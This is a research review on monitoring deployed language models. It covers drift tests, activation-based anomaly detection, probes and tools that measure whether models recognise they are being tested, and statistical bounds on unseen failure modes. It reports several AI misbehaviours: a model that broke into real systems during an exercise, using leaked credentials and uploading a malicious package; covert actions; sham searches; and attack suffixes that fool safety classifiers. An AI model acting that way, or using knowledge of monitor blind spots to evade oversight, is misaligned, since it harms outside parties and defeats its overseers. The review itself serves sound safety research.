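A window test can pool weak evidence from many inputs, but how it pools them matters a great deal. Suppose normal scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and follow a normal distribution. A new mode of computation appears in 1 of every 1,000 inputs and raises their scores by 4. The mean score therefore rises by 0.004. For 80% power at the 5% level, a test on the mean needs

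n = [(1.645 + 0.842) / 0.004]² ≈ 387,000 inputs

Counting extreme scores needs far fewer inputs than testing the mean. A window of 10,000 inputs contains about 10 from the new mode, and about 5 of those score above 4. Normal inputs add 0.3 such scores on average. An alarm set to trigger at three or more such scores has about 90% power and a false alarm rate of 0.4%. On the same window, the test on the mean has only 11% power, even though it allows 5% false alarms.

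The mean detects the new inputs poorly because it includes the noise from every normal input. The 10 new inputs add 40 to the window's total score, but the total for 10,000 normal inputs has a standard deviation of 100. Counting only the scores above 4 excludes almost all of that noise.

The test on the mean does better than the count when a small shift is spread across many scores. If every score rises by 0.05, the total rises by 500, or five standard deviations, and the test on the mean almost always detects it. The expected number of scores above 4 rises only from 0.32 to 0.39, so the count raises an alarm in 0.7% of windows. An operator who doesn't know which kind of change to expect can run both tests and give each half of the allowed false alarm rate.

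The count is only as reliable as the estimate of how often normal inputs score above 4. If scores were normally distributed, the rate would be about 1 in 32,000, but real scores often have heavier tails. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, each window would contain about 10 high scores by chance. Keeping false alarms under 5% would then require setting the alarm at 16 high scores, and power would fall to 43%. Estimating the rate takes a lot of data. With normally distributed scores, an evaluation of 50,000 inputs would contain only one or two above 4.

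The same trade-off applies to testing the data's columns separately or together. When Singh shifted a single column of the income records, separate tests on each column detected up to 90% of the changed days, while MMD, which compares all the columns together, detected almost none with its default settings.

A cumulative test can detect a small change if it lasts. In Leong's simulations, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on windows of 100 scores reached 80% power only when shifted prompts made up at least 20% of the traffic. CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the evidence, reached the same power at 4%, after an average of about 930 prompts. But the simulations drew the shifted scores from an idealised distribution and started each test exactly when the change began. On varied harmless traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate was 6.6% in one run and nearly 100% in another. Leong does not reconcile the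 two rates or claim that CUSUM is robust.

### Repeated users and other dependence

These calculations assume that inputs are independent, but a few heavy users can send many of the inputs in a window. In a small manual review, Seegmiller and Preum found that high-volume users tended to send variations of one template. Such repetition raises the false alarm rate, as clusters of new features do. If high scores on normal traffic always came in groups of three, because one user sent three variants of each odd but harmless prompt, the false alarm rate in the example above would rise from 0.4% to 10%. Counting the users who send high-scoring inputs, rather than the inputs themselves, prevents this.

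Dependence also affects tests on the mean. If each conversation contains k messages whose scores have a correlation of r with one another, the variance of the mean is larger by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)r

With 20 messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.3 between messages in the same conversation, the variance of the average is 6.7 times what it would be if the messages were independent, so 10,000 messages carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. If the threshold is set for 5% false alarms as though the messages were independent, the actual rate would be about 26%.

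Leong recommends sampling by session for the same reason, but warns that it does not make past and future traffic interchangeable. The baseline must span events such as school terms and product launches to show how far they move the score. According to *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), traffic that keeps changing may inflate the long-run false alarm rate of even a sequential test, which is designed for continuous checking, so the operator should set the level by how many false alarms are tolerable over the whole period. Xie adds that an alarm may invalidate the old calibration, in which case the operator has to rebuild it under the new conditions.

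### Monitors on the same streams

Studies use such different traffic and thresholds that their results are hard to compare. Running several monitors on the same stream gives more useful evidence. Leong did this with four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real jailbreaks. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifiers' scores eventually raised an alarm in all 800 streams, but for 106 of them it also raised one before the shift or on a matching stream with no shift. The shifts were large, because the prompts went from harmless to mostly harmful.

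A betting test that keeps 50 bets running from different starting points had false alarm rates of 0.0–1.0% across the four classifiers, compared with 2.0–9.5% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It also did not need a separate threshold for each classifier. But its normal streams were drawn from the same 500 scores it used as a reference, so its false alarm rate on fresh traffic could be higher. It was much less sensitive in some cases. When shifted prompts rose gradually to 20% of the traffic, it detected 13% of changes in the scores of Llama Guard, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected 97%.

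Even a comparison on the same streams can be unfair if the tests have different amounts of reference data. When 30% of prompts were shifted, another betting test detected 10 of 10 changes and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected 4 of 10, but the betting test had 500 reference scores and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had only 100. When Leong gave both tests the same 500 scores, both detected all ten changes, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was faster.

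In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran six detectors on two small language models that choose from a list of options. The table gives the share of changes that four of the detectors caught when every input after the change was shifted. Each range spans the results for the two models.

| Monitor | New subject area | New mix of categories | Altered answer options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
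| Nearest-neighbour distance between hidden states | 97–98% | 0% | 0–1% | 5–6% |
| Model's highest option probability | 97–98% | 0% | 8–34% | 2–5% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a score that predicts errors | 97–99% | 0% | 31–33% | 3–7% |
| Mix of predicted answers | 94–97% | 95–99% | 64–70% | 6–10% |

Hidden states are a model's activations at its layers, here averaged over the input text at the final layer. The distance between them did not reveal the new mix of categories because each news story still resembled earlier ones. That may be the right result for a monitor of untested computation, since the model probably processed each story as before and its accuracy did not fall. The distance also could not reflect changes to the answer options, because the researchers had left the options out of the average.

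The target false alarm rate was 5%, and the highest observed rate was 10%. That was five alarms in only 50 normal streams, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 22%.

Unequal false alarm rates can also make a ranking misleading. Liu and colleagues ran seven detectors on the same windows of embedded prompts. When attack queries made up 5% of a window, Mahalanobis distance detected 70.5% of attacks and MMD detected 59.0%, but Mahalanobis distance flagged 14.2% of normal windows, compared with 0.3% for MMD. When the share of attack queries was 10%, MMD detected more attacks and still had fewer false alarms.

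### Hidden states compared with input encodings

None of these comparisons shows whether hidden states reveal more than another model's encoding of the same inputs, and studies that compare the two directly are very rare. Saeed and colleagues compared hidden states with the model's outputs, and Liu and colleagues compared different tests on a single encoding of the prompts.

In a subset of Leong's experiment, MMD on the safety classifiers' own embeddings, taken from the layer before the output, detected all 120 shifted streams. Its false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 10%, based on 30 normal windows per classifier. Leong did not run the same test on embeddings from a separate model, which might well have been equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The study therefore lacks the comparison needed to show whether the classifiers' own embeddings work better.

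When embeddings have more entries than there are examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, so only held-out results count as evidence for hidden states. In the study, a linear classifier perfectly separated the embeddings of old and new prompts for three of the four safety classifiers. To check this result, Leong randomly split unchanged prompts into groups of 300 and 200. On one safety classifier's 768-entry embeddings, the linear classifier still reached 94% accuracy on its training data, but its AUROC on held-out data was 0.53, close to chance. Held-out testing matters especially for large language models, whose activations have thousands of entries.

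*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It applies the same distance measure to prompts encoded by a sentence-embedding model and by three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But the method compares each prompt containing an injected instruction with a clean version of the same prompt, which an operator would not have. It also fine-tunes the encoders for the task, so it doesn't test the ordinary activations of a monitored model.

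Simple output measures are another necessary baseline because they can outperform a standard distance score on activations. *AP-OOD* (2026) compares several scores on a language model with 160 million parameters and five kinds of unfamiliar text, including clinical notes and tweets. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text, had an average AUROC of 0.776, while Mahalanobis distance on activations had 0.678. At thresholds that caught 95% of the unfamiliar text, perplexity flagged 59% of ordinary text and Mahalanobis distance flagged 76%. The paper's own method, which learns how to weight different tokens' activations, had a higher AUROC of 0.867 but still flagged 56% of ordinary text.

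Internal signals also give researchers more choices to make after seeing the results, such as which layer to report. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations averaged an AUROC of 0.549 across layers on the inference questions, but reached 0.726 at the best layer.

Monitoring a second model can work better when someone attacks the first. Leong used 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that attack software had optimised to make one classifier score them as safe. A monitor of that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. A monitor of Llama Guard's scores detected it in 14 of 40, because the suffixes had not fooled Llama Guard. The runs reused the same few prompts and the monitors used output scores, so the result is only weak evidence about monitoring hidden states.

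A fair experiment would use the same test, reference set and windows for both encodings, and set both thresholds to give the same false alarm rate. It would include harmless inputs in new languages and hidden triggers in ordinary prompts, since internal signals should have the greatest advantage there.

### The methods side by side

The figures below come from different models and traffic, so they show how much evidence each method has and do not rank the methods.

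| Method | What it detects best | Data needed | Cost | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on prompt embeddings | Changes in a sizeable share of prompts | Evaluation prompts and many normal windows | Low: one embedding per prompt | 0.3% of windows for MMD on stable traffic (Liu and colleagues) |
| Sequential test on output scores | Small changes that last | Scores on normal traffic | Very low | 0.0–1.0% for one betting test; conflicting results for CUSUM (Leong) |
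| Test on the mix of predicted answers | Changes in how often the model gives each answer | Normal answer frequencies and a fixed list of answers | Very low | 6–10% against a 5% target (Saeed and colleagues) |
| Distance score on activations | Single inputs unlike the reference set | Activations for the reference set | Low if the operator can read activations | 76% of ordinary text at 95% detection (*AP-OOD*); 98% of harmless Swahili conversations for a combined monitor (Feng and colleagues) |
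| Two-sample test on activations | Changes in how the model represents a whole window | Activations for the reference set and normal windows | Moderate | 0–10%, from 30 windows per classifier (Leong) |
| Count of features new since the evaluation | Concepts the evaluation never activated | A sparse autoencoder and a record of active features | Moderate, after training the autoencoder | Calculated rates only, which assume independent prompts |
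| Functional attribution | Outputs that depend on different parameters from trusted ones | Thousands of trusted examples and access to the parameters | High: 12 to 26 seconds per input | No rate for harmless new traffic |
| Circuit comparison | Changes of mechanism or accuracy across many inputs | Matched sets of examples, with repeated extractions | Very high: nearly ten GPU-hours per circuit in small models | No rate for ordinary language traffic; circuits vary widely between repeated extractions |

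## When the model computes differently because it is being tested

Language models can often detect that they are being tested, and this may change how they process the rest of the prompt. Researchers call this detection "evaluation awareness", whether it appears in the model's output or only in its internal representations. It can remain a difference between evaluation and deployment even when developers match the two on format, length and topic. If it changes the computation, a reference set built from tests records computation that ordinary use may rarely trigger.

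### What the model says

The easiest way to measure this is to search a model's reasoning and replies for remarks about being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did so in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In their simulated scenarios, a model helps with research at an AI company and has chances to sabotage it. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

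These rates are a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI figures for two later releases. When AISI asked the models after each interaction whether it was an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two releases, so a developer who counted only those would have concluded that awareness was falling.

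The count also depends on the grader's instructions. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had GPT-5.4 grade replies under two rubrics. For the fully trained versions of Olmo 3, an open model, GPT-5.4 found signs of evaluation awareness in 3–6% of replies under the strict rubric and 57–67% under the loose one. Most of the extra cases were ordinary reasoning about an assigned role.

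Asking a model directly shows what it can recognise when prompted. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each of 12 models up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether someone needed the output or was scoring it. The share of "evaluation" answers separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.76 for the weakest models and 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit on spontaneous awareness, provided the models answer honestly, because the questions prompt a model to look for clues.

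Some of the separation between evaluation and real transcripts may have nothing to do with recognising tests. Chats made up 76% of the evaluation transcripts and 56% of the real ones, so a model that labelled every chat an evaluation would get an AUROC of 0.60. Which model wrote a real transcript also explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. This effect remained when the judging model rewrote up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, a deeper version of the method in OpenAI's deployment simulation. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using real transcripts from the same model family as the model under test.

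### Linear probes

A probe needs no statement from the model. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as a real user's request and the other as an evaluation. At each layer, they calculated

v = average over pairs of [a(real user) − a(evaluation)]

where a is the activation at the prompt's last token. A new prompt's score is the length of its activation along v, and a low score means that the prompt looks like a test. The researchers then scored 100 real prompts from WildChat and 100 from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and repeated this with ten different samples. In all six open models, which had up to 49 billion parameters, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7.

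Heidari and colleagues made two checks that the probe was not merely responding to topic or format. They built its direction from pairs of prompts matched in topic, style and length, so those differences could not shape it, and they found that random directions stayed near an AUROC of 0.5. But they acknowledge that the test prompts did differ in these ways, and a direction built from matched pairs can still respond to such differences. In one model, when they averaged scores over all tokens, the middle layers separated the two groups the opposite way from how they had in calibration on mathematics and trivia benchmarks. This is a reason for concern because a general sense of being tested should not reverse between benchmarks.

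The probe scores also barely predicted which replies would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side of the probe's direction did make replies mention a test more often in three of the four models tested. The direction can therefore influence what a model says, but this doesn't show that it tracks whether the model recognises a test on ordinary prompts.

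Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, probed 11 models and found that evaluation awareness did not grow steadily with size. In Gemma 2, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the benchmark. They could not complete its questions from their openings, and they predicted the questions less well than similar text.

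The best layer for the probe moved from near the end of the network in small Qwen 2.5 models to near the beginning in large ones. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, but a simpler explanation fits at least one of them. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the best layer was the first of 48, and Manek recorded activations before each layer's processing. Activations entering the first layer encode only individual tokens, so a probe that averages them is detecting which words the prompt contains, which an input-space test could also do.

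Devbunova, whose rewriting experiment showed that a probe was detecting layout, also tried the reverse case, using test items in conversational form. The standard probe labelled none of them as evaluation, while a probe trained on both formats labelled all of them correctly. However, the second probe was trained and tested on items from the same four collections, so it may have learned to recognise the collections. Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation.

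### Turning activations into text

A probe can look only for a distinction that someone has chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool developed at Anthropic that produces open-ended descriptions instead. It uses two copies of the monitored model. One copy receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt version accurate, measured by

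share of variance explained = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h is the activation, ĥ the rebuilt version and h̄ the average activation. The finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers keep them readable by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary documents, but the descriptions still contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur over several tokens.

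To measure Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. They counted a transcript as aware if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. Of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool, 2 counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. With only 50 coding transcripts, the true rate for internal coding use could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so evaluations with rates just above 5% are not clearly different from it.

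The researchers made several checks for topic and format.

- Similar topics. They included real traffic that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, which resembles many safety tests. Measured awareness stayed low there too.
- Grading. The grader had to distinguish a reference to testing from a mere description of the task's format. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.
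- Realistic rewrites. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11. But the rewriting also removed exam features such as lettered answers, so a tool that responded to format would have given the same result.
- Steering. They added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, or subtracted it. Measured awareness moved as expected on all six evaluations. The prompts stayed the same, which rules out format, but the tool was partly reading back a signal that the researchers had inserted.

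These checks suggest that the tool picks up a representation of testing, but they don't show how often it misses one. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the tool found less awareness than the model openly stated. Sampling may explain part of this. If 100 of a response's 5,000 tokens carried the signal, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss all of them 36% of the time. But the tool found no sign of awareness even in tokens next to the model's own remarks about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

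Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply the missing ground truth by training a model to reveal its awareness with a symbol. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 fictional documents about AI models that add "§" to an answer whenever they recognise a test. Further training reduced discussion of tests in the model's reasoning, but on the MMLU benchmark it still mentioned a test question in 17.0% of cases, compared with 34.5% for the original model. The symbol appeared on 99.7% of MMLU questions and 14.8% of WildChat prompts. On a set of harmful requests, it appeared 5.0% of the time, and 94.3% of the time when the system prompt described the interaction as an evaluation. The symbol therefore depends partly on the idea of being evaluated and not only on how the question looks, although it rarely appeared on tests involving tools, regardless of the system prompt.

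The researchers used the symbol to check ten linear probes, 22 readings from a method that translates activations into likely words, and several versions of a model trained to answer questions about activations. None reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. The comparison did not include Anthropic's tool. All the methods were built on the original Qwen model and applied to the retrained one, so the retraining may have caused some failures. Even so, most of the cues were obvious, such as exam-style questions, and subtler tests would probably be harder.

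### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

A model may suspect it is being tested because of the task, such as a request to make another AI system less inclined to protect itself, or because of the environment, such as tool results that look invented. Souly and colleagues separated these causes with three sets of transcripts.

| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| AISI staff using Claude Code | Real | Real |
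| Summaries of those tasks, run again in the test system | Real | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | Written for the test | Simulated |

The top two rows differ mainly in environment, and the bottom two in task. When models saw one transcript from each of the top two rows and had to pick which one was the evaluation, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. They were much better at telling sabotage tests from real use, and often cited the high stakes. AISI needed the middle row to know whether to improve the simulation or accept that the tasks themselves were unusual. The control is imperfect because Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the real transcripts, while each model produced its own reruns.

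A test can still be representative if the task itself makes the model suspect that it is being tested, because the same task should raise the same suspicion when users later bring it to the model. Suspicion caused by a poor simulation does not arise in deployment.

Realistic simulations remain hard to build. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the more realistic of two transcripts, one from a simulated safety test and one from real use, in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. If the two were indistinguishable, the simulated one would be chosen half the time. It was chosen in 10% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2% for Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then had copies of the tested model criticise each step of the simulation and choose the most realistic version, which raised the rates to 26% and 7%. The real transcripts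 were everyday chats, so part of the remaining gap comes from the difference in tasks.

### When the sense of being tested is missing

A monitor fitted on evaluations could raise an alarm on all real traffic simply because that traffic lacks the signs of a test. In the earlier example of normally distributed activations with 4,096 entries, suppose that one direction tracks evaluation awareness and that real inputs lie four standard deviations from the evaluation average in that direction. Their squared Mahalanobis distance then rises by about 16. This hardly matters for single inputs, because the squared distance already varies with a standard deviation of about 90. A threshold set for 5% false alarms would flag about 7% of real inputs. But over a window of 1,000 inputs, the average squared distance has a standard error of only 2.9, so a test on that average would raise an alarm on practically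 every window.

Such an alarm correctly detects different computation, but it doesn't show whether users have brought new tasks. An operator who raises the threshold to silence it may miss smaller changes that matter more.

The operator can use AISI's design to find the cause by running the monitor on real sessions and on the same tasks repeated in the test environment. The repeated sessions should match the real ones in model and length. If only the real sessions set off alarms, the environment is the likely cause, and the operator can add reviewed real sessions to the reference set. If both set off alarms, the evaluation probably lacked those tasks.

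None of the studies in this section ran an anomaly detector, so the size of the problem is unknown. It may be smaller than calculated, because real use also includes inputs that look like tests, such as pasted exam questions and jailbreak attempts.

### Familiar computation on real systems

The opposite error is to treat familiar computation as safe. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model also used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database.

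In the Mythos 5 incident, a monitor that compared the model's internal computation with a reference set of ordinary hacking exercises might have found nothing unusual. The model was doing the same kind of work, and in its reasoning it repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic did not test such a monitor, but it did test one that reads the model's reasoning. That monitor would have missed the incident because it concluded from the reasoning that no real harm was possible. Whether an action reaches a real system depends on the network connections, so an operator has to check those as well as the model.

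### Whether awareness changes behaviour

In July, Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool result from the incident in isolation, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated evidence as real at only 1% of its steps. Anthropic also applied its activation-to-text tool to 234 steps where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. At 44 of these steps (19%), the tool's description of the model's activations indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the tool can invent details.

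Anthropic then replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, signs of a real network raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original upload, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do it. An unreleased research model responded more strongly. It always backed off within ten steps when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never did when the inserted statement was that the target was simulated.

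Treating its surroundings as a test made one model more likely to take harmful actions, while the other often carried on after acknowledging that the target might be real. These results complicate the usual worry that models behave better when they recognise a test.

Other experiments, several of which Donnelly and colleagues review, have found effects of different sizes. Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted or removed thoughts about evaluation in models' reasoning and changed how often the models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes in open models and found at most small effects on the answers. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered activations and found effects that differed in size and direction between models. Models that mention tests more often also tend to score as safer, but that correlation could have other causes.

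Making tests more realistic doesn't settle the question either, because it changes the situation as well as the model's awareness of being tested. In experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, more realistic tests drew more worrying behaviour from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and less from GPT-5.5. The realistic versions had fewer blunt orders and built up more gradually. GPT-5.5's worst scores had come mainly from drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic versions rarely created the conditions for such steps. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. A cleaner experiment would keep the task and the evidence fixed, change only the model's internal representation of being tested, and measure both what the model does and what it says.

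## What an alarm or its absence supports in a safety claim

Operators monitor deployment so they can make statements about safety to customers, regulators or their own managers. A statement such as "this model is safe for approving invoices" combines three claims, and each needs different evidence.

- Applicability. The evaluation applies to this traffic, because real invoices set off the same computation as the test invoices did, under similar conditions.
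- Detection. If traffic begins to set off a new mode of computation, the monitor will catch it.
- Rate. Misbehaviour stays below a stated level, such as 100 wrongful approvals per million invoices.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. If the model handles every real invoice as it handled the test invoices, but repeats a mistake that the scorers missed, the applicability claim is true but the rate claim may be false. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, similarly divides its safety argument into separate claims about harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It lists as a limitation that the context-dependent kind may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

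| Signal | Applicability | Detection | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on prompts | Can reveal topics, languages or formats missing from the evaluation | Catches changes that affect a sizeable share of prompts | No direct evidence |
| Activation distance or unseen features | Can reveal internal states missing from the evaluation | Can flag single inputs, but the share it catches is unknown | No direct evidence |
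| Functional attribution or circuit comparison | Comes closest to testing for the same mechanism | Good results on planted backdoors, but too slow for all traffic | Indirect: circuit similarity tracks accuracy in image models |
| Graded or labelled replies | Show whether scores for the graded behaviour carried over | Catch a new mode only if it changes that behaviour | Direct evidence |

Prompt tests and internal signals can more easily refute the applicability claim than establish it. One confirmed gap, such as contract summaries the evaluation never included, shows that the evaluation doesn't cover all the traffic. A close match is weaker evidence, because two inputs can produce similar monitor readings and still trigger different mechanisms in the model.

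### What a quiet period proves

Suppose a monitor has checked n inputs and found no new mode. Let q be the share of inputs that set off such a mode, and s the monitor's sensitivity, the probability that it catches any one of them. If the inputs are independent, the probability of catching none is

(1 − qs)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nqs)

This falls to 5% when nqs is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the share is

q ≤ 3/(ns)

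For a million inputs, the limit is 6 per million if s is 0.5 and 60 per million if s is 0.05. If s is 0, a period without alarms provides no evidence, however long it lasts.

Almost all monitors raise some false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a monitor would raise about 10,000 alarms in a million normal inputs. "No alarms" then has to mean that reviewers dismissed them all, and s has to account for the chance that they dismissed a true one. If the monitor catches 90% of new-mode inputs, a slower check confirms 95% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the confirmed inputs, s is 0.68 and the limit is 4.4 per million. If reviewers have time for only a tenth of the alarms, chosen at random, the limit rises to 44 per million.

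Inputs from one conversation aren't independent, so it is safer to count conversations. A million messages, at 20 per conversation, make 50,000 conversations. If the monitor would catch half of the conversations that contain a new mode, the limit is 120 such conversations per million. This limit applies only to the period observed, since users may bring new tasks the following week.

The bound also leaves out misbehaviour in familiar computation. Let h be the overall rate of misbehaviour, h_F the rate when the computation is familiar and h_N the rate when it is new. Then

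h = (1 − q)h_F + q·h_N ≤ h_F + q

If an evaluation finds no misbehaviour in 50,000 prompts, the 95% upper limit on h_F is 60 per million, provided the scorers miss nothing and familiar traffic has the same mix as the evaluation. Adding the limit on q gives a total of 66 per million if s is 0.5 and 120 if s is 0.05. The limits on h_F and q hold together with at least 90% confidence. If s is 0.5, a perfect monitor would lower the total only from 66 to 63, while doubling the size of the evaluation would lower it to 36. An operator in that position would therefore gain more from enlarging the evaluation than from improving the monitor.

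Williams and colleagues used this type of bound at OpenAI, although they audited conversations, not activations. They searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for previously unlisted kinds of misalignment and found none. They assumed that the audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten such kinds. A kind with a true rate of 29 per million should appear about 20 times in the sample, and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For ten kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%, so the team could rule out new kinds above that rate.

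The weak point is the assumption that the audit finds every behaviour that appears ten times. The evidence for this assumption is that the same kind of audit would have found, before release, calculator hacking, which is OpenAI's name for the sham browser searches described in the first section. The researchers call this evidence limited because it concerns one relatively common behaviour. If the audit recognised only half of all occurrences and still had to recognise ten to find a behaviour, the limit would double to 57 per million.

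### Why nobody knows the sensitivity

To measure s, an operator needs inputs known to cause a new mode. Backdoors provide them, because the trigger labels the abnormal cases. New modes that arise naturally have no such label, and once an operator has collected enough examples of one to measure s, that mode is no longer unknown.

How well a detector catches backdoors doesn't show how well it would catch natural modes, which may share most of their parts with normal behaviour. Sensitivity also varies across backdoors. In Lyons Keenan and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.55 to 0.94 depending on the trigger and the amount of training.

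Planting more backdoors improves the estimate of how often the monitor detects them, but the estimate applies only to mechanisms produced in the same way. If an operator plants 20 different mechanisms and the monitor detects all 20, the operator can be 95% confident that it would detect at least 86% of such mechanisms. A careful claim would therefore state the kind of change it covers, for example "new modes at least as easy to detect as these planted ones occur in fewer than 6 inputs per million".

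OpenAI has a similar problem with monitors that read its models' reasoning and tool use. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, the company acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitors miss in open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests.

An operator can avoid relying on s by reviewing random inputs that the monitor did not flag. But establishing a limit of 6 per million would take 500,000 reviews with no new mode found. Reviewers also see only text, so if the model approves a valid invoice because it contains "as agreed last spring", they see a correct approval.

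### Monitoring disagreement

Two methods try to detect harm directly instead of inferring it from novelty. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* describes D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which needs no correct answers from deployment. It uses the fact that many different models can fit the same reference data. If those models agree on a new input, the reference data probably determine the answer, but if they disagree, the deployed model's answer is partly a guess.

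D3M works in three steps.

1. Train the classifier with a final layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each label instead of a single score. Random draws from these ranges give many alternative sets of answers.
2. Draw a window of m reference inputs and find the alternative that disagrees most often with the model's own answers. Repeat this for many windows to learn how large the maximum disagreement normally gets.
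3. Do the same for a window of deployment inputs, and raise an alarm if the maximum disagreement exceeds, say, 95% of the reference values.

The statistic is

φ = max over alternatives k of (number of inputs where alternative k and the model differ) / m

Suppose that in 95% of reference windows of 50 inputs, the alternative that differs most from the model does so on at most 6 inputs. If an alternative differs from the model on 11 inputs in a deployment window, D3M raises an alarm.

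The theory assumes that only the mix of inputs changes and the correct answer to each input stays the same. Under that assumption, if the model's error rate rises, the model disagrees with the correct rule more often than before. If the alternatives include that rule, at least one of them therefore shows more disagreement with the model.

The reverse inference, from an alarm to more error, is much weaker. According to the paper, more disagreement implies more error if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ limits how far the two distributions differ in the probability they give to any event, and ε is the error allowed on the reference data. But an inequality used in the same proof implies that disagreement can't rise by more than κ, so no real shift can meet this condition. An alarm is therefore evidence that the reference data don't settle the answers, but it doesn't prove that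 the model gets more of them wrong.

The guarantee on false alarms has a similar gap. Under a "non-deteriorating" shift, an idealised version of D3M keeps its false alarm rate close to the chosen level. A shift is non-deteriorating if no well-fitting alternative model disagrees with the deployed model more than before. The guarantee therefore does not cover a model that correctly answers questions on a new topic while some of these alternatives get them wrong. The bound also requires many training examples relative to the model's complexity, and the paper's examples of suitable models are linear models and decision forests.

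D3M can also miss harm because it tracks only the maximum disagreement rate between the model and any alternative. Suppose alternative A disagrees with the model on 10% of reference inputs and 4% of deployment inputs, while alternative B disagrees on 2% of reference inputs and 9% of deployment inputs. B's increase may signal a real failure, but the maximum has fallen from 10% to 9%. The paper proves that in such cases the detection rate is no better than roughly the false alarm rate, however many inputs the operator collects.

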